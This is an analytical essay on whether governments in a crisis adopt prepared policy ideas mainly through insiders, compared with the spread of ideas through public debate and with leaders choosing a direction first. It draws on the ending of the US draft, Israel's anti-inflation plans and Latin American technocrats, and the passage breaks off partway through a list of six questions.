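# Whether prepared ideas need people inside government to be adopted in a crisis

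## The claim and its terms

In a crisis, governments often act on proposals developed years earlier. People disagree about how those proposals reach the people who can enact them. One answer, the insider claim, is that a government adopts an idea mainly when the people who developed it, or their allies, already hold posts in a ministry, a central bank or a leader's office when the crisis begins. The answer matters to anyone promoting a policy on a limited budget, who must choose whether to spend it on writing and publishing or on getting people into government.

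The best-known statement on the subject is in the preface that the American economist Milton Friedman wrote for the 1982 reissue of *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), his book against the growth of government. Friedman argued that governments have so much inertia that they change course only in a crisis, real or perceived, and that what they do then depends on "the ideas that are lying around". He therefore saw it as the job of people like himself to develop alternatives to existing policy and keep them available "until the politically impossible becomes politically inevitable". He thought that books changed few minds, and attributed the change in opinion to experience of the Vietnam War, inflation, high taxes and reform programmes that disappointed their supporters.

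There are no people in the passage. Ideas lie around, a crisis comes, action follows, and Friedman never mentions who picks an idea up or how it gets from a bookshelf to the desk of someone with authority. Later readers have tended to leave the gap open. Vipul Naik, an advocate of open borders whose comment appears in *Having "ideas that are lying around"*, hopes that followers of mainstream ideologies "can pick them up" when a crisis comes, which still leaves out the route. (The economist Bryan Caplan, whom the same page quotes, doubts even the part about crises. Caplan thinks reason gets its best hearing when things are going well.)

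Friedman's own count suggests that an idea's being available is not enough to get it adopted. His 1962 book lists fourteen government activities that he considered unjustified. Twenty years later, he counted one that the United States had abolished, the military draft, and said that the country had moved further from his principles on many of the others.

At a forum published by the Nixon Foundation as *Ending the Draft* (2012), several of Nixon's former aides described how that one success came about. In December 1966 Martin Anderson, who taught at Columbia's business school, argued over dinner that Richard Nixon would be the best Republican candidate for 1968. Another guest worked at Nixon's law firm, and within days a partner there telephoned Anderson. He joined a small group that met about once a week to work out the candidate's positions. When the group took up the draft in March 1967,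 Anderson had just finished an article by Friedman against it and offered to write a paper, though the others were sceptical. (A companion page, the Nixon Foundation's *Ending The Draft*, dates Friedman's New York Times article against the draft to May, so if the aides remember the month correctly, Anderson had read something earlier.) Nixon received a fuller version of the paper in July, sent about thirty copies to military and political friends for comment, and told a reporter in November that he favoured an all-volunteer force.

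Anderson followed Nixon into the White House in 1969. The defence secretary, Melvin Laird, wanted his own department to study the question for a year. Nixon instead appointed a commission of fifteen under a former defence secretary, Thomas Gates. On Anderson's advice, he chose five members who supported the draft, five who opposed it, including Friedman, and five who were undecided. The commission unanimously recommended a volunteer force in February 1970, and the government's authority to draft lapsed in July 1973.

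So an idea that was lying around did reach a president, through a dinner party. It is harder to tell whether the dinner party mattered. The Nixon Library's *Martin Anderson (Donated Materials)* credits Anderson with a "central role" from conception to implementation. The Pentagon's OSD Historical Office says that public dissatisfaction led Nixon to call for an end to the draft, and treats the commission's real task as finding a way to end it. Anderson, speaking more than forty years later to an audience of Nixon's admirers, insisted that Nixon was the one who did it. The end of the draft is consistent with all three explanations, whether the cause was an ally inside government, an angry public or a determined president.

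### The terms

Much of the vocabulary comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, whose 1984 study of policymaking in Washington is still the usual reference. To see how the terms work, suppose some parents in a small town want a pedestrian crossing outside a primary school.

A *prepared idea* is a proposal worked out before a crisis in enough detail for a government to enact or order it quickly. The parents have one if they have a drawing, a price and a draft of the council's order, but not if they only have a petition asking the council to do something about traffic.

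An *insider position* is a post in a ministry, central bank, legislature's staff or leader's office whose holder helps draft decisions or advises on them. The town's traffic engineer, who writes the options paper for councillors, has such a post, but the receptionist in the same town hall does not. An *inside contact* is an official or officer who can pass an outsider's proposal to decision-makers. The mayor's secretary is one if she has a child at the school and puts the folder in the mayor's evening reading, even if she drafts none of it.

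The *agenda* is the list of problems to which officials are paying serious attention, and the *alternatives* are the proposals they seriously consider for a problem on that list. Road safety is on the town's agenda once the council sets aside Tuesday evening to discuss it. If the alternatives on Tuesday are speed bumps, a warden and a lower speed limit, the parents who wanted a crossing won't get one, even though the council is discussing their problem, because nobody included a crossing among the proposals.

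A *policy window* is a short period in which a problem, a proposal and political will coincide and change is possible. For example, a window might open when a car hits a child in May, council elections fall in June, and a proposal is already prepared. It might close by September, when the council has moved on to a dispute about the library. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, restating Kingdon's theory, describe the window as an often brief chance to join separate streams of problems, policies and politics.

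A crisis is different from a window. Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, a review of this literature, cites research by Thomas Birkland finding that accidents and disasters do not automatically open windows. Much depends on how clear the causes are and whether organised groups are ready to use the event. Signé also distinguishes attention from adoption, which happens only when a government selects one idea among competing alternatives and formally makes it policy. Some researchers accordingly divide the window in two. In an agenda window, a problem meets a proposal, and in a decision window, the proposal has to survive vetoes and the balance of party votes. By Signé's definition, Nixon's radio address against the draft in October 1968 was a promise rather than adoption.

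How one counts cases also depends on whether an idea's author is inside government or only an ally is. In 1969 Friedman was an author of the case against the draft and Anderson was the ally inside government, though Anderson was partly an author too, since he had written the memorandum himself.

Insiders also differ in how long they stay in government. A *career official* is a permanent civil servant who stays when governments change, and a *political appointee* is chosen by the leader or a minister and usually leaves with them. Jonathan Rose, a Nixon appointee, spent much of 1969 looking for a way to remove General Lewis Hershey, the long-serving head of the draft system. The White House settled on promoting Hershey to an advisory post with a fourth star. Bill Hopkins, a career official who had worked in the White House since Calvin Coolidge's presidency, then showed Rose an earlier memorandum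 to President Johnson that proposed the same thing.

The last distinction is whether insiders joined the government before or after its leader chose the policy. Friedman did get a government role, as a member of the Gates Commission, but Nixon had by then favoured a volunteer force for more than a year. A leader who has already chosen a policy will recruit people who believe in it, so their presence is a result of the choice. Counting them as insiders without checking the dates would make nearly every case seem to support the insider claim.

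### Three strengths of the claim

People who say that ideas need someone inside may mean any of three things:

- (a) The strict form: governments adopt no prepared idea unless its authors are inside when the crisis breaks.
- (b) The contact form: governments adopt no prepared idea unless its authors have at least one inside contact.
- (c) The odds form: being inside only raises the chance of adoption.

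Each form of the claim leads to different advice. If the strict form is true, a research institute whose staff never take government posts is wasting its time. If the contact form is true, the institute needs a few well-placed contacts. If the odds form is true, a government post is one of several ways to improve an idea's chances, and the institute should weigh it against others, such as a better-drafted proposal.

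The end of the draft is hard to reconcile with the strict form of the claim. Conscription had become a serious political problem by early 1967, when neither Friedman nor Anderson held a government post. A defender could count a candidate's staff as a future leader's office, but then the claim would no longer be about people in government. Defenders of the strict form would also have to explain Chile's free-market programme of 1973, which economists wrote outside government.

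The draft story does not refute the contact form, but perhaps no story of an adopted proposal could. Only officials can enact a policy, so every adopted proposal passes through some official's hands, and a historian who looks hard enough will always find a person who passed it on. To keep the contact form from being true by definition, one has to specify in advance that a contact is a named person who was in post when the crisis broke and who took the proposal to those who decided.

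### Why success stories are not enough

Most evidence for the insider claim consists of successes. Someone traces the history of a famous reform and finds that it had a supporter inside government. Game Theory 101's *Selecting on the Dependent Variable* gives an example of how this method can mislead. Nearly everyone who has died had been drinking water, so a study of only the dead would make water look lethal.

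The standard treatment in political science is Geddes (1990), *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*. Scholars had concluded that controlling labour unions helps growth, because Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico all did so and grew fast. Geddes objected that studying only fast-growing countries collects "only half the information needed", because it doesn't check whether slow-growing countries did the same. She scored developing countries on labour repression and compared the scores with growth from 1960 to 1982. Within East Asia, where growth was unusually high, repression accounted for 56 per cent of the variation. Across the wider set it accounted for 7 per cent, and more repression went with slightly slower growth. Slow-growing countries repressed labour just as often as fast-growing ones. A study of reform that looks only at governments famous for reforming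 risks the same mistake.

All the information relevant to the insider claim fits in a table with four cells, where each case is one prepared idea in one crisis.

| | Government adopted the idea | Government did not adopt it |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone inside when the crisis broke** | A | B |
| **Nobody inside when the crisis broke** | C | D |

"Someone inside" means an author in the strict form of the claim and an inside contact in the contact form. Cell A holds the success stories, which are compatible with every form of the claim but can't establish any of them on their own. Cell B holds the insiders who failed, and many cases there would mean that a post guarantees little. Cell C holds ideas that governments adopted although nobody was inside. Cell D holds proposals that had no one inside and were not adopted. It is the hardest to fill because few people write about proposals that were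 ignored. Friedman's list is of some help because he published it beforehand. Thirteen of its fourteen entries had not been adopted in 1982 and so belonged in the right-hand column, though an entry on a list is much less developed than a prepared idea.

Which cells matter depends on the form of the claim. The strict and contact forms both assert a necessary condition, one without which adoption never happens, and for such claims the warning against studying successes goes too far. Dion (2011), in *Evidência e Inferência em Estudos Comparados*, the Portuguese translation of a 1998 article, points out that a condition fails to be necessary only if the outcome occurs without it. Adopted ideas are therefore the right place to look. A single well-documented case in C makes the claim false as stated, however many failed insiders there are in B. An empty C would still not prove that the insiders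 did anything, as the water example shows.

The odds form needs all four cells. It amounts to the inequality

A / (A + B) > C / (C + D)

or in words: among ideas with someone inside, governments adopt a larger share than among ideas with nobody inside. Sekhon, in *Quality Meets Quantity* (2004), shows how much turns on this. Geddes had tested a theory that foreign military threats bring on social revolutions, using Latin American cases. One of the six military defeats she listed preceded a revolution. Two revolutions, in Mexico and Nicaragua, came without a recent defeat, which is fatal if defeat is supposed to be necessary. But those two came from all the remaining cases, a much larger group, so revolution was still more frequent after defeat, and Sekhon concludes that the data support the theory once one reads it as a claim about probability. The same table can sink a strict claim and support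 a modest one.

Sekhon adds that a difference between two rows like these is interesting only as a guide to what would have happened otherwise, which here means whether this government would have adopted this idea without that person. The rows may differ for other reasons, most obviously because a leader who already wants an idea both hires its supporters and enacts it. The best comparison would keep the idea and the leader the same and change only who was inside, but history seldom provides one. The military draft is a partial example. Barry Goldwater promised to abolish the draft as a presidential candidate in 1964, and President Johnson ordered a study, after which the Defense Department judged a volunteer force unfeasible and too expensive. Five years later, much the same idea was adopted. Anderson was in the White House by then, but there was also a different president, the war was far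 less popular, and the army was losing faith in conscription.

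## Why being inside might decide which ideas are adopted

From the 1970s on, American economics departments spread the idea that taxes should distort people's choices as little as possible, and governments responded differently. New Zealand went further than any other advanced economy in lowering tax rates and closing loopholes. Ireland kept granting tax breaks, including some for seaside resorts and multistorey car parks. Norway passed a large market-oriented reform in 1992, while Denmark resisted such a reform for much longer. All four governments had access to the same ideas, so access can't explain the difference.

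Johan Christensen argues in *The Power of Economists within the State* that the influence of economic knowledge "depended crucially on the position established by economic experts inside the state". New theories reached ministers through economists in countries where economists had held central ministry posts since the post-war decades, and had much less effect where economists had stayed at the margins of the administration. Christensen compared New Zealand with Ireland and Norway with Denmark because the countries in each pair have similar economies, welfare states and cultures. He also drew on nearly eighty interviews with ministers, officials and others. He accepts that the findings may not apply to larger countries, since all four are small and their politicians and officials know one another well.

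This is a strong form of the insider claim, though it concerns a profession's long dominance of a ministry rather than one author's presence when a crisis begins. An idea's author may not need to work there if the staff learned the idea at university. Related research covers technopols (economists who hold high political office) and epistemic communities (networks of like-minded experts who may work in several governments at once).

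### How a post turns into influence

Campbell (2002), in *Ideas, Politics, and Public Policy*, a review of the research, complained that studies often fail to specify how an idea leads to a policy. People who think ideas need insiders can answer by pointing to several practical advantages of being inside government, most of which appear in Israel's fight against inflation in the 1980s. Mandelkern and Shalev (2010), in *Power and the Ascendance of New Economic Policy Ideas*, compared two plans with the same unusual remedy of tying Israeli prices to a foreign currency as well as cutting the budget. Finance minister Yoram Aridor and his adviser Yakir Plessner prepared the first, and the government disowned it in October 1983. A team led by Michael Bruno, a professor in Jerusalem, prepared the second, and the government adopted it in July 1985.

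Insiders often know that a crisis is coming before other people do. Officials who are planning a devaluation can expect a jump in prices that the public doesn't yet know to expect. When the first Israeli plan became public, policymakers already knew that the price index due at the end of the month would be bad. It showed a rise of 21 per cent in one month. This advantage is smaller in a slow crisis. Israeli inflation had been climbing for a decade, so any economist in the country could have started preparing a plan.

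Being inside government matters because officials choose much of what a minister reads. As Christensen points out, they have privileged access to politicians and take part in drafting, and their expertise helps them raise problems, assess other people's proposals and warn of flaws in existing policy. They can also use their access to stop an idea. For example, Moshe Mandelbaum, the governor of Israel's central bank, raised objections to Aridor's plan with the prime minister and other members of the cabinet. He also tried to discourage the American government from supporting the plan, which depended on American aid.

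A minister who can't check an economic argument has to judge the person making it, and Aridor and Plessner had weak reputations. Most economists thought their earlier policies, which included cutting import duties a few months before an election, had been irresponsible. Plessner also came from a department of agricultural economics that other Israeli economists thought little of. Bruno, by contrast, had an international reputation and had once been a senior adviser to the finance ministry. Eitan Berglas, a former head of the ministry's budget division, disliked the central remedy in both plans. He publicly opposed Aridor and Plessner's plan, but Mandelkern and Shalev found that he resisted less when the plan was Bruno's.

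Someone also has to turn ideas into legal texts. An economist may propose that the central bank stop financing the government's deficit and that real wages fall by a tenth. In Israel, ending the deficit financing required an amendment to the law governing the bank, and the 1985 team planned to cut real wages by emergency decree. An official who has drafted such texts before knows which measures need a vote in parliament and which need only a signature, and can have both kinds ready in days.

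The text must then get past everyone with the power to obstruct it. The Israeli government delayed the 1985 plan until after elections in the Histadrut, the national labour federation. Leaders of the Labour Party and the Histadrut then agreed on smaller wage cuts and fewer layoffs, and the government gave up cutting wages by decree. Ariel Sharon, whose ministry had to run the price freeze, voted against the plan in cabinet but then cooperated fully. An outsider could hardly have arranged any of this or known to wait for the union elections.

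Finally, someone has to stay in government to carry the policy out. Oliver and Pemberton, in *Learning and Change in Twentieth-Century British Economic Policy*, distinguish the adoption of an idea from the later battle inside the administration to make it routine. A ministry can accept new instruments while keeping its old aims. The economist John Maynard Keynes wanted governments to manage total spending to keep unemployment low. The British Treasury began to manage spending in this way but remained committed to balanced budgets. By the 1950s Keynesian economists had posts in the government's Economic Section, and according to *Britain in the 1950s* (2001) they kept the Treasury's opposition marginal for much of the decade.

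Some of these advantages don't require a government post. A friend in the ministry can pass on a warning or arrange a meeting, and a retired official can help with the drafting. Trust can come from a career outside government, as Bruno's largely did. Bruno's circle also put pressure on their own government through the United States, which made its aid conditional on a joint working group that included economists from outside both governments. The Israeli members used their American colleagues' support to promote their plan. But clearing a text with other departments and defending it for years afterwards are much harder from a university. The case for a post is therefore strongest for policies that need many people's approval or years of defence, and weaker for decisions a leader can make quickly and alone.

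### Hall's three kinds of viability

The political scientist Peter Hall argued that an idea must be viable in three ways before a government will act on it. This is the best-known account of what an idea needs besides supporters. It appears in the conclusion of *The Political Power of Economic Ideas* (1989), a book Hall edited that compares how different countries received Keynes's theories.

Economic viability means that the idea appears capable of solving the problem that the country faces. What counts is how it looks to those deciding, since nobody yet knows whether it will work. (Even the designers of Israel's 1985 plan were unsure.)

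Political viability means that an idea suits the aims of the governing party and the interests of the groups that party relies on. Hall gives an example in a later essay, *Brother, Can You Paradigm?* (2013). Politicians had been glad to take responsibility for full employment while they could deliver it. When unemployment and inflation rose together in the 1970s, they wanted a doctrine that would make markets responsible for unemployment instead. Milton Friedman's monetarism did this and also offered a remedy for inflation.

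An idea is administratively viable if it fits what the responsible officials already believe about good policy and the state is able to carry it out. Keynes's proposals required the government to steer total spending, which it couldn't do without national accounts and a staff to compile them. Britain acquired both during the Second World War. Staffing still affects what a state can do. In *To save Britain, Burnham must take on the Treasury*, the economist Paul Collier (2026) contrasts Norway's team of forty well-paid oil-tax specialists with the British Treasury, where young staff move on after a few years and the oil-tax regime has changed 25 times in fifty years. The article is a polemic and doesn't show that inexperience caused the changes, but a tax that needs experienced specialists to run it is more practical in Norway than in Britain.

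Most of the support for the insider claim comes from this third condition, administrative viability. An insider knows what the department will refuse on principle and what its computers and staff can handle, and can write the proposal to fit. An outsider may produce a proposal that is economically sound and popular but that an experienced official can quickly dismiss. But administrative viability is only one of Hall's three conditions, and having colleagues in the ministry does little to help an idea that would split the governing party.

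Hall doubted that officials lead the largest changes. In *Policy Paradigms, Social Learning, and the State* (1993), he traced Britain's turn from Keynesian economics to monetarism to a contest between political parties, after repeated failures had weakened the authority of the government's own experts. Oliver and Pemberton reply that the earlier turn towards Keynes doesn't fit that pattern, because the dispute took place within the administration and officials changed their minds gradually, under the pressure of war. If both accounts are right, how much it helps to have a supporter in government depends on whether the parties are fighting over the issue. A party that has just won an election on an idea has less need of an official to recommend it.

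### Who gets through the door

Margaret Weir, writing in Hall's 1989 volume, argued that recruitment rules determine which experts get inside government and are heard. The British Treasury chose its officials young, promoted them from within and controlled much of the advice that reached ministers, so economists with unfamiliar views had few ways in. American presidents could appoint outsiders to senior posts, so new ideas got an early hearing. The same features later had the opposite effect, because an idea that entered one American agency still had to get past the other agencies and Congress, whereas one that the Treasury accepted spread through the whole British government.

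Weir's argument implies that a single contact inside government helps an idea's advocates more in a closed system than in an open one. If the advocates of dozens of competing ideas each have a contact in Washington, having one gives them little advantage.

Britain has become less closed since then, though perhaps not by much. Andrew Turnbull, retiring as head of the civil service in 2005, called the British model "an extreme" because permanence "goes right to the very top". He also conceded, in a lecture quoted in Global Dashboard's *The problem of an independent civil service* (2008), that the service had been "a closed world" for too long, but said this was changing. The Institute for Government (2022), a London think tank, found that the biggest barrier to recruiting outside specialists was a shortage of specialist jobs, especially senior ones. Collier complains that most Treasury recruits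 still come straight from graduate courses in a few subjects at a few universities.

The slogan "personnel is policy" is a common version of the insider claim in American politics. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, used it as the title of an essay arguing that political control of appointments need not drive out expertise. Its example is Uhler, who ran the federal Steamboat Inspection Service for nearly twenty years under both parties. According to a contemporary report, he had not known that anyone was considering him for the job.

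Recruiting specialists makes a ministry responsive to new thinking in their field but may make it less open to ideas from anyone else. Christensen notes that organisations which hire almost entirely from one discipline absorb its new theories as each generation of graduates arrives. Whoever controls hiring can also choose people who already agree with them. Wallis and Dollery (2003), in *Policy Formulation and Cultural Re-Invention Within the New Zealand Treasury*, describe how the head of such a department can shape its outlook through strategic recruitment. New Zealand is one of Christensen's main cases, so some of the influence credited to its economists may belong to the people who hired them.

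A crisis can also bring outsiders into government. Keynes and other academic economists were outside the British government when the Second World War began. The war brought them in, and the 1941 budget used Keynesian methods to restrain inflation. Collier describes a similar case in the Covid-19 pandemic. Kate Bingham, a health-sector venture capitalist, came in on the initiative of the government's chief scientist, Patrick Vallance, and wanted to commit money to many vaccines knowing that some would fail. Treasury staff would have blocked the funding if politicians at the top had not overruled them. These cases count against the strict claim that an idea needs people who are already inside government when the crisis begins, and suggest that being easy to recruit may sometimes be as good.

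### What the claim predicts

If the insider claim is right, similar countries should adopt different policies when their ministries employ different kinds of people, as New Zealand and Ireland did. Policies should also weaken when the officials who understand them leave. Within a single case, records should show an official changing a politician's mind.

That last test is hard to meet. Christensen warns that the presence of economists in a ministry proves nothing about their influence, and says a researcher needs evidence of what the officials and the decision-makers each wanted at the start, what the officials did to get their way, whether they reached the decision-makers, how the decision-makers responded, and how closely the result matched what the officials wanted. Filling in the details of a policy that the minister already favoured does not count as influence. For example, to credit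 Martin Anderson with ending the American draft, a historian would have to know what Nixon thought about conscription before he read Anderson's paper.

The claim is weaker whenever insiders have a plan ready and the government refuses it. Israel in 1983 is an especially clear case. Aridor was the finance minister and Plessner was deputy governor of the central bank, and they were about two months from putting their plan into effect when someone leaked it. The prime minister repudiated it at once and Aridor resigned. This shows that a very senior post is not enough to get a plan adopted, though one refusal can't disprove that insiders improve the odds.

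It is harder to say what the post lacked. Mandelkern and Shalev stress the standing of the people and the cohesion of the team, and think the 1983 plan would have failed even in 1985. But politics had also changed. The 1983 government had a bare majority and an election less than a year away, while in 1985 the two main parties governed together and neither gained by attacking the plan. The 1985 plan also cut spending more deeply. Mandelkern and Shalev acknowledge that they have no case of a strong team in bad political conditions, which would separate the two explanations.

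A plan adopted even though its authors had no contacts inside government would be stronger evidence against the claim that such contacts are necessary. Bruno's history suggests what that might look like. He had argued in print for tying Israeli prices to a foreign currency as early as 1981. If the cabinet had taken the idea from that article four years later, without any official bringing it in, the claim would have failed. But Bruno's team included the director general of the finance ministry, the prime minister's economic adviser and the head of research at the central bank.

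## Two rival explanations: ideas already in circulation, and leaders' own choice

The claim that prepared ideas need people inside government has two main rivals. One is that an idea held by enough educated people will reach whoever is in office, so its supporters don't need government posts. The other is that leaders and the coalitions behind them settle on a direction and then appoint people who already favour it.

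Each rival explanation fits some of the cases described so far. Michael Bruno had argued in print for his remedy for Israeli inflation four years before the cabinet adopted it, which gave the idea time to spread. Richard Nixon endorsed a volunteer army more than a year before he could appoint anyone to the White House.

### How ideas might reach officials on their own

In *The Intellectuals and Socialism* (1949), the economist Friedrich Hayek tried to explain why socialism was gaining ground in one country after another even though, as far as he could tell, most economists had always opposed it. He attributed this to a large class of "secondhand dealers in ideas", which included journalists, teachers, clergymen, novelists and radio commentators, as well as doctors and scientists when they talked about subjects outside their own fields. He argued that these people need not be original or even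 especially intelligent, but that everyone else hears about new ideas mainly through them, including experts when the subject is not their own.

Hayek thought the process took decades. Theorists had worked out socialism long before workers took any interest in it. Socialism won over intellectuals in Germany by the end of the nineteenth century, in England and France around the First World War, and apparently in the United States after the Second. Once the more active intellectuals held certain beliefs, he considered the spread of those beliefs through the rest of society "almost automatic and irresistible".

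Hayek also gave a reason to stay out of government. An economist who favours free markets and wants officials to listen has to seem practical and realistic, and speculating about first principles would put that reputation at risk. Socialists had no such reputation to lose, so they were free to describe a whole new society, and this attracted the intellectuals. People who had confined themselves to what seemed practicable found that even this became impossible, because public opinion had moved and they had done nothing to guide it. If he is right, a movement that sends its best thinkers into ministries gains influence now but loses it later.

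In *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), John Maynard Keynes wrote that practical men who believe themselves free of intellectual influence "are usually the slaves of some defunct economist". He argued that few people take up new economic or political theories after the age of twenty-five or thirty, so the ideas that civil servants and politicians apply to current events are seldom the newest. If so, nobody has to introduce a theory to senior officials, because they learned it as students, decades before they had the authority to act on it.

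Milton Friedman's career looks like good evidence for the circulation argument. The journalist Binyamin Appelbaum, quoted by the Hoover Institution, says Friedman refused a job in Washington but his writings "seized the imagination of policymakers". Friedman reached officials abroad in the same way. Leeson (2000), in *Inflation, Disinflation and the Natural Rate of Unemployment*, recounts his lecture tours of Australia. On the first, in 1975, he met Don Stammer, an economist who at one time helped run research at the Australian central bank. Stammer was so impressed that he forgot the questions he had planned to ask. When Friedman returned in 1981, he told his audience that it was hard to speak of a world business cycle but easy to speak of "a world climate of opinion".

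More recent defenders of Friedman's view emphasise preparation and timing. *The Milton Friedman Model of Policy Change* (2025), a forum post for newcomers to Washington policymaking, says that they overestimate how hard it is to reach officials. According to the post, anyone can book a meeting with congressional staff, and the conversation will often go well, but nothing follows because officials see no point in pushing an issue before a crisis. The post therefore advises advocates to publish their predictions, wait for a crisis that fits, and then point to "a binder of policy proposals". One of its examples is the American bank rescue of 2008, which Congress passed about three weeks after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. The model also appeals to some who dislike Friedman's politics. In Pluralistic's *Ideas Lying Around* (2023), Cory Doctorow calls him a monster but says he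 was right about this.

### What circulation leaves unexplained

A reader who replied to the forum post warned policymakers to expect many prepared proposals in any serious crisis, from groups that vary widely in foresight and honesty. The circulation argument explains why leaders have proposals to choose from, but not which one they adopt.

Hayek described how intellectuals select ideas, but his description makes the problem worse. They judge a new idea by how well it fits their general picture of the world, and he thought that the vaguer an idea was, the more widely it might spread. One of his examples is the belief that conscious organisation is always better than leaving things to spontaneous processes. A prepared idea is nearly the opposite, since its value in a crisis lies in its detail. A minister who has absorbed a general faith in planning from the climate of opinion still has to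 decide which industries to take over, at what price and under what law.

Hayek conceded that when people of other views direct policy, intellectuals usually carry it out, and "the decision on the detail" often determines the net effect. He counted this as another way for circulating ideas to prevail. But a person who settles the details of a policy inside a ministry is an insider, even if that person's ideas came from public debate.

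The reception of *The Road to Serfdom*, Hayek's attack on socialism, can be read as a warning against confusing readership with influence, but it is a poor test of his theory. The Dallas Fed (1999) recounts that the University of Chicago Press had to reprint the book three times in the first three weeks, and that the Book-of-the-Month Club distributed 600,000 copies of a condensed version. In 1945 the Labour Party took power in Britain, intending to carry out many of the policies the book condemned. But those sales were to Americans, who had no vote in the British election. Hayek would also have expected a Labour victory in 1945 if British intellectuals had turned to socialism a generation earlier, around the First World War.

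The theory is hard to test. Hayek set no limit on how long governments may take to adopt an idea, so if intellectuals hold a view that no government has adopted, he could say that one eventually will. He also based the theory on one doctrine that had succeeded, and did not look for doctrines that intellectuals had embraced and governments had ignored.

Differences between countries are a more serious difficulty for the circulation explanation. Johan Christensen found that the same economic theories were available in Ireland and New Zealand. Yet New Zealand alone among developed countries ended up with no exemptions from its value-added tax and no tax incentives for private retirement saving. A defender of the circulation explanation could answer that the theories had spread further among New Zealand's officials. But that concedes most of the argument, because it makes adoption depend on whom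 the ministry had hired and what they had studied. Keynes's remark about age has the same consequence. If officials act on what they learned before thirty, recruitment decides which theories a government will have at hand thirty years later. Keynes's own theory reached the British budget faster, in 1941, within five years of his book, but only once he was in government himself.

The forum post's point about access is also weaker in an emergency, when officials who could spare a stranger half an hour in a quiet month may not have the time. Another reader, discussing the upheaval in American federal agencies in early 2025, thought it an excellent time to propose things but added that officials were probably not talking to "anyone they didn't trust before all this chaos started". The forum post offers no evidence against this, since it lists laws that Congress passed quickly but doesn't trace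 who wrote them or how the drafts reached Congress.

So the circulation of ideas probably affects which kinds of proposal seem respectable more than which one a government enacts. That still matters a lot, because an official is unlikely to put forward a plan that all their colleagues think is mad.

### Leaders who choose first and hire afterwards

A third reader of the forum post asked whether the Trump administration was a counterexample to the model, since it had made many changes well outside accepted opinion without an immediate crisis. The argument that leaders make their own choices easily explains this case, because a leader who arrives with a direction in mind needs only staff who will follow it.

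Leaders can usually find such staff. The sociologists Berman and Hirschman point out in Work in Progress that economists widely agree on the need for carbon taxes, but this agreement hasn't made the taxes any easier to sell politically. Economists disagree about minimum wages, and every politician seems able to find one who will say what she wants to hear. The LPE Project essay *When It Comes to the History of Economics* describes part of the service that government economists provide as "channeling the inclinations of those in power".

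Appointments may also be partly for show. In *The Ubiquitous Rise of Economists*, Markoff and Montecinos (1993) ask why economists in many countries had moved from advising ministers to holding the highest offices. They accept that technical knowledge is an important reason for economists' entry into government, but they regard the top appointments as "to an important degree a ceremonial display", with economists in a role like that of priests. A government can get technical advice from an economist without making them finance minister, but the appointment shows the world what sort of government it is.

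The political scientist Ben Ross Schneider, in an essay on Latin America in Pensamiento Iberoamericano, argues that presidents appointed technocrats to attract investment. Around 1990, presidents who had won office on very different platforms all handed economic policy to these officials, whose authority rested on technical training and who favoured free trade, privatisation and deregulation. Schneider found accounts of the technocrats' own skill and connections incomplete because presidents make the appointments in these countries, so an explanation must also cover what presidents gain. During the debt crisis of the 1980s, owners of capital had been sending it abroad. They couldn't observe how governments made decisions, but they could see whom presidents appointed, and took this as a sign of future policy.

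If Schneider is right, technocrats should do best where investors are most frightened. He compares Mexico with Brazil. Total investment fell by about a third in Mexico between 1981 and 1984 and by 29 per cent in Brazil. Over the next three years it recovered by 35 per cent in Brazil but only 2 per cent in Mexico. Capital flight between 1978 and 1988 totalled 28 per cent of Mexico's national income, against 8 per cent of Brazil's. Mexico reformed earlier and more radically.

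The choice of ministers also fits this explanation. Carlos Menem won Argentina's presidential election in May 1989 after a campaign of vague promises, and investors had no reason to think that he believed in markets. Within two weeks he had chosen Miguel Roig, a director of the conglomerate Bunge y Born, as economy minister. Roig owed Menem nothing politically, which made his appointment a more convincing signal of Menem's commitment to markets. Fernando Collor, who became Brazil's president in 1990, already had a reputation as a free-marketeer and so had less need to signal his views through appointments. Few of his main economic appointees were known for free-market views, and one senior adviser had voted for his left-wing opponent, but his government still pursued market reforms.

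Of this evidence, Collor's case is the hardest to reconcile with the insider claim. If market reforms came from believers in the ministry, his government, which had few, should not have produced them. But it is only one case, and Schneider admits that the information on Mexico doesn't settle the matter there. Miguel Centeno, who studied the Mexican technocrats, objects that they believed in what they were doing and investors also wanted the same thing, so nobody can say how much the technocrats' beliefs and the investors' wishes each contributed.

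Drawing on Indonesia and the Philippines as well as Chile, Khoo (2014) similarly treats technocracy as an appendage of political power. In Khoo's view, highly placed technocrats can't be disinterested backroom experts, because planning an economy and distributing its resources are political from the start.

### Why a leader's choice may not settle the policy

A leader's direction is seldom detailed enough to enact. Menem knew whom he wanted to reassure, but his economic programme was still undefined when he won. A president in that position may adopt whichever plan is finished or has a trusted adviser behind it. The insider claim is strongest in explaining this choice of plan, which the leaders-choose argument largely leaves unexplained.

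A leader's wishes can't fully explain a policy when insiders take it further than the leader intended. Schneider cites John Waterbury's study of four countries, in which presidents handed market reforms to small "change teams". The teams could do little without the president's support, but they sometimes designed reforms that went further than the president had wanted.

A crisis also doesn't determine which policy a president will choose. José López Portillo in Mexico and Alan García in Peru also faced capital flight, and both tried to stop it by nationalising banks. Their successors courted investors instead. Schneider acknowledges that presidents don't respond mechanically, and that arguments about delegation can't predict when a president will hand over power. Part of the difference must lie in what each president thought would work, and those beliefs also need explaining.

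Even an appointment made purely as a signal depends on earlier work by others, because investors have to recognise what the new minister stands for. Schneider thinks free-market economics served this purpose well because it was simple and coherent and came with a complete set of prescriptions. He adds that business elites in several Latin American countries had paid for institutes to bring a more sophisticated version of it into business debate. Leaders were therefore choosing among ideas that others had spent years developing and publicising. More generally, the economist Dani Rodrik argues in Project Syndicate's *The Tyranny of Political Economy* that both political power and "the poverty of our ideas" limit economic change.

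The three accounts are thus compatible in many cases. A doctrine can become respectable through books and teaching, a president can adopt it to win over investors, and an official can decide which version becomes law. Such cases provide little evidence about which account matters most. Cases in which something is missing are more useful, such as a plan that had no publicity, a programme whose authors held no government posts, or a reform that nobody believed in.

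### Six questions that divide the three accounts

1. Do governments in a crisis use staff-held plans, meaning prepared ideas that officials themselves wrote and kept? If the insider claim is right, these should have a large advantage, since both the text and its authors are at hand. If circulation is what counts, a plan that nobody outside had heard of should do badly. If leaders choose, such a plan may sit in a drawer for years until a leader wants what is in it.

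2. Must an idea's authors be inside before the crisis begins? The strict form of the insider claim requires it. On the circulation argument it makes no difference where the authors are. If leaders choose, any posts the authors get should come after the leader has picked their programme.

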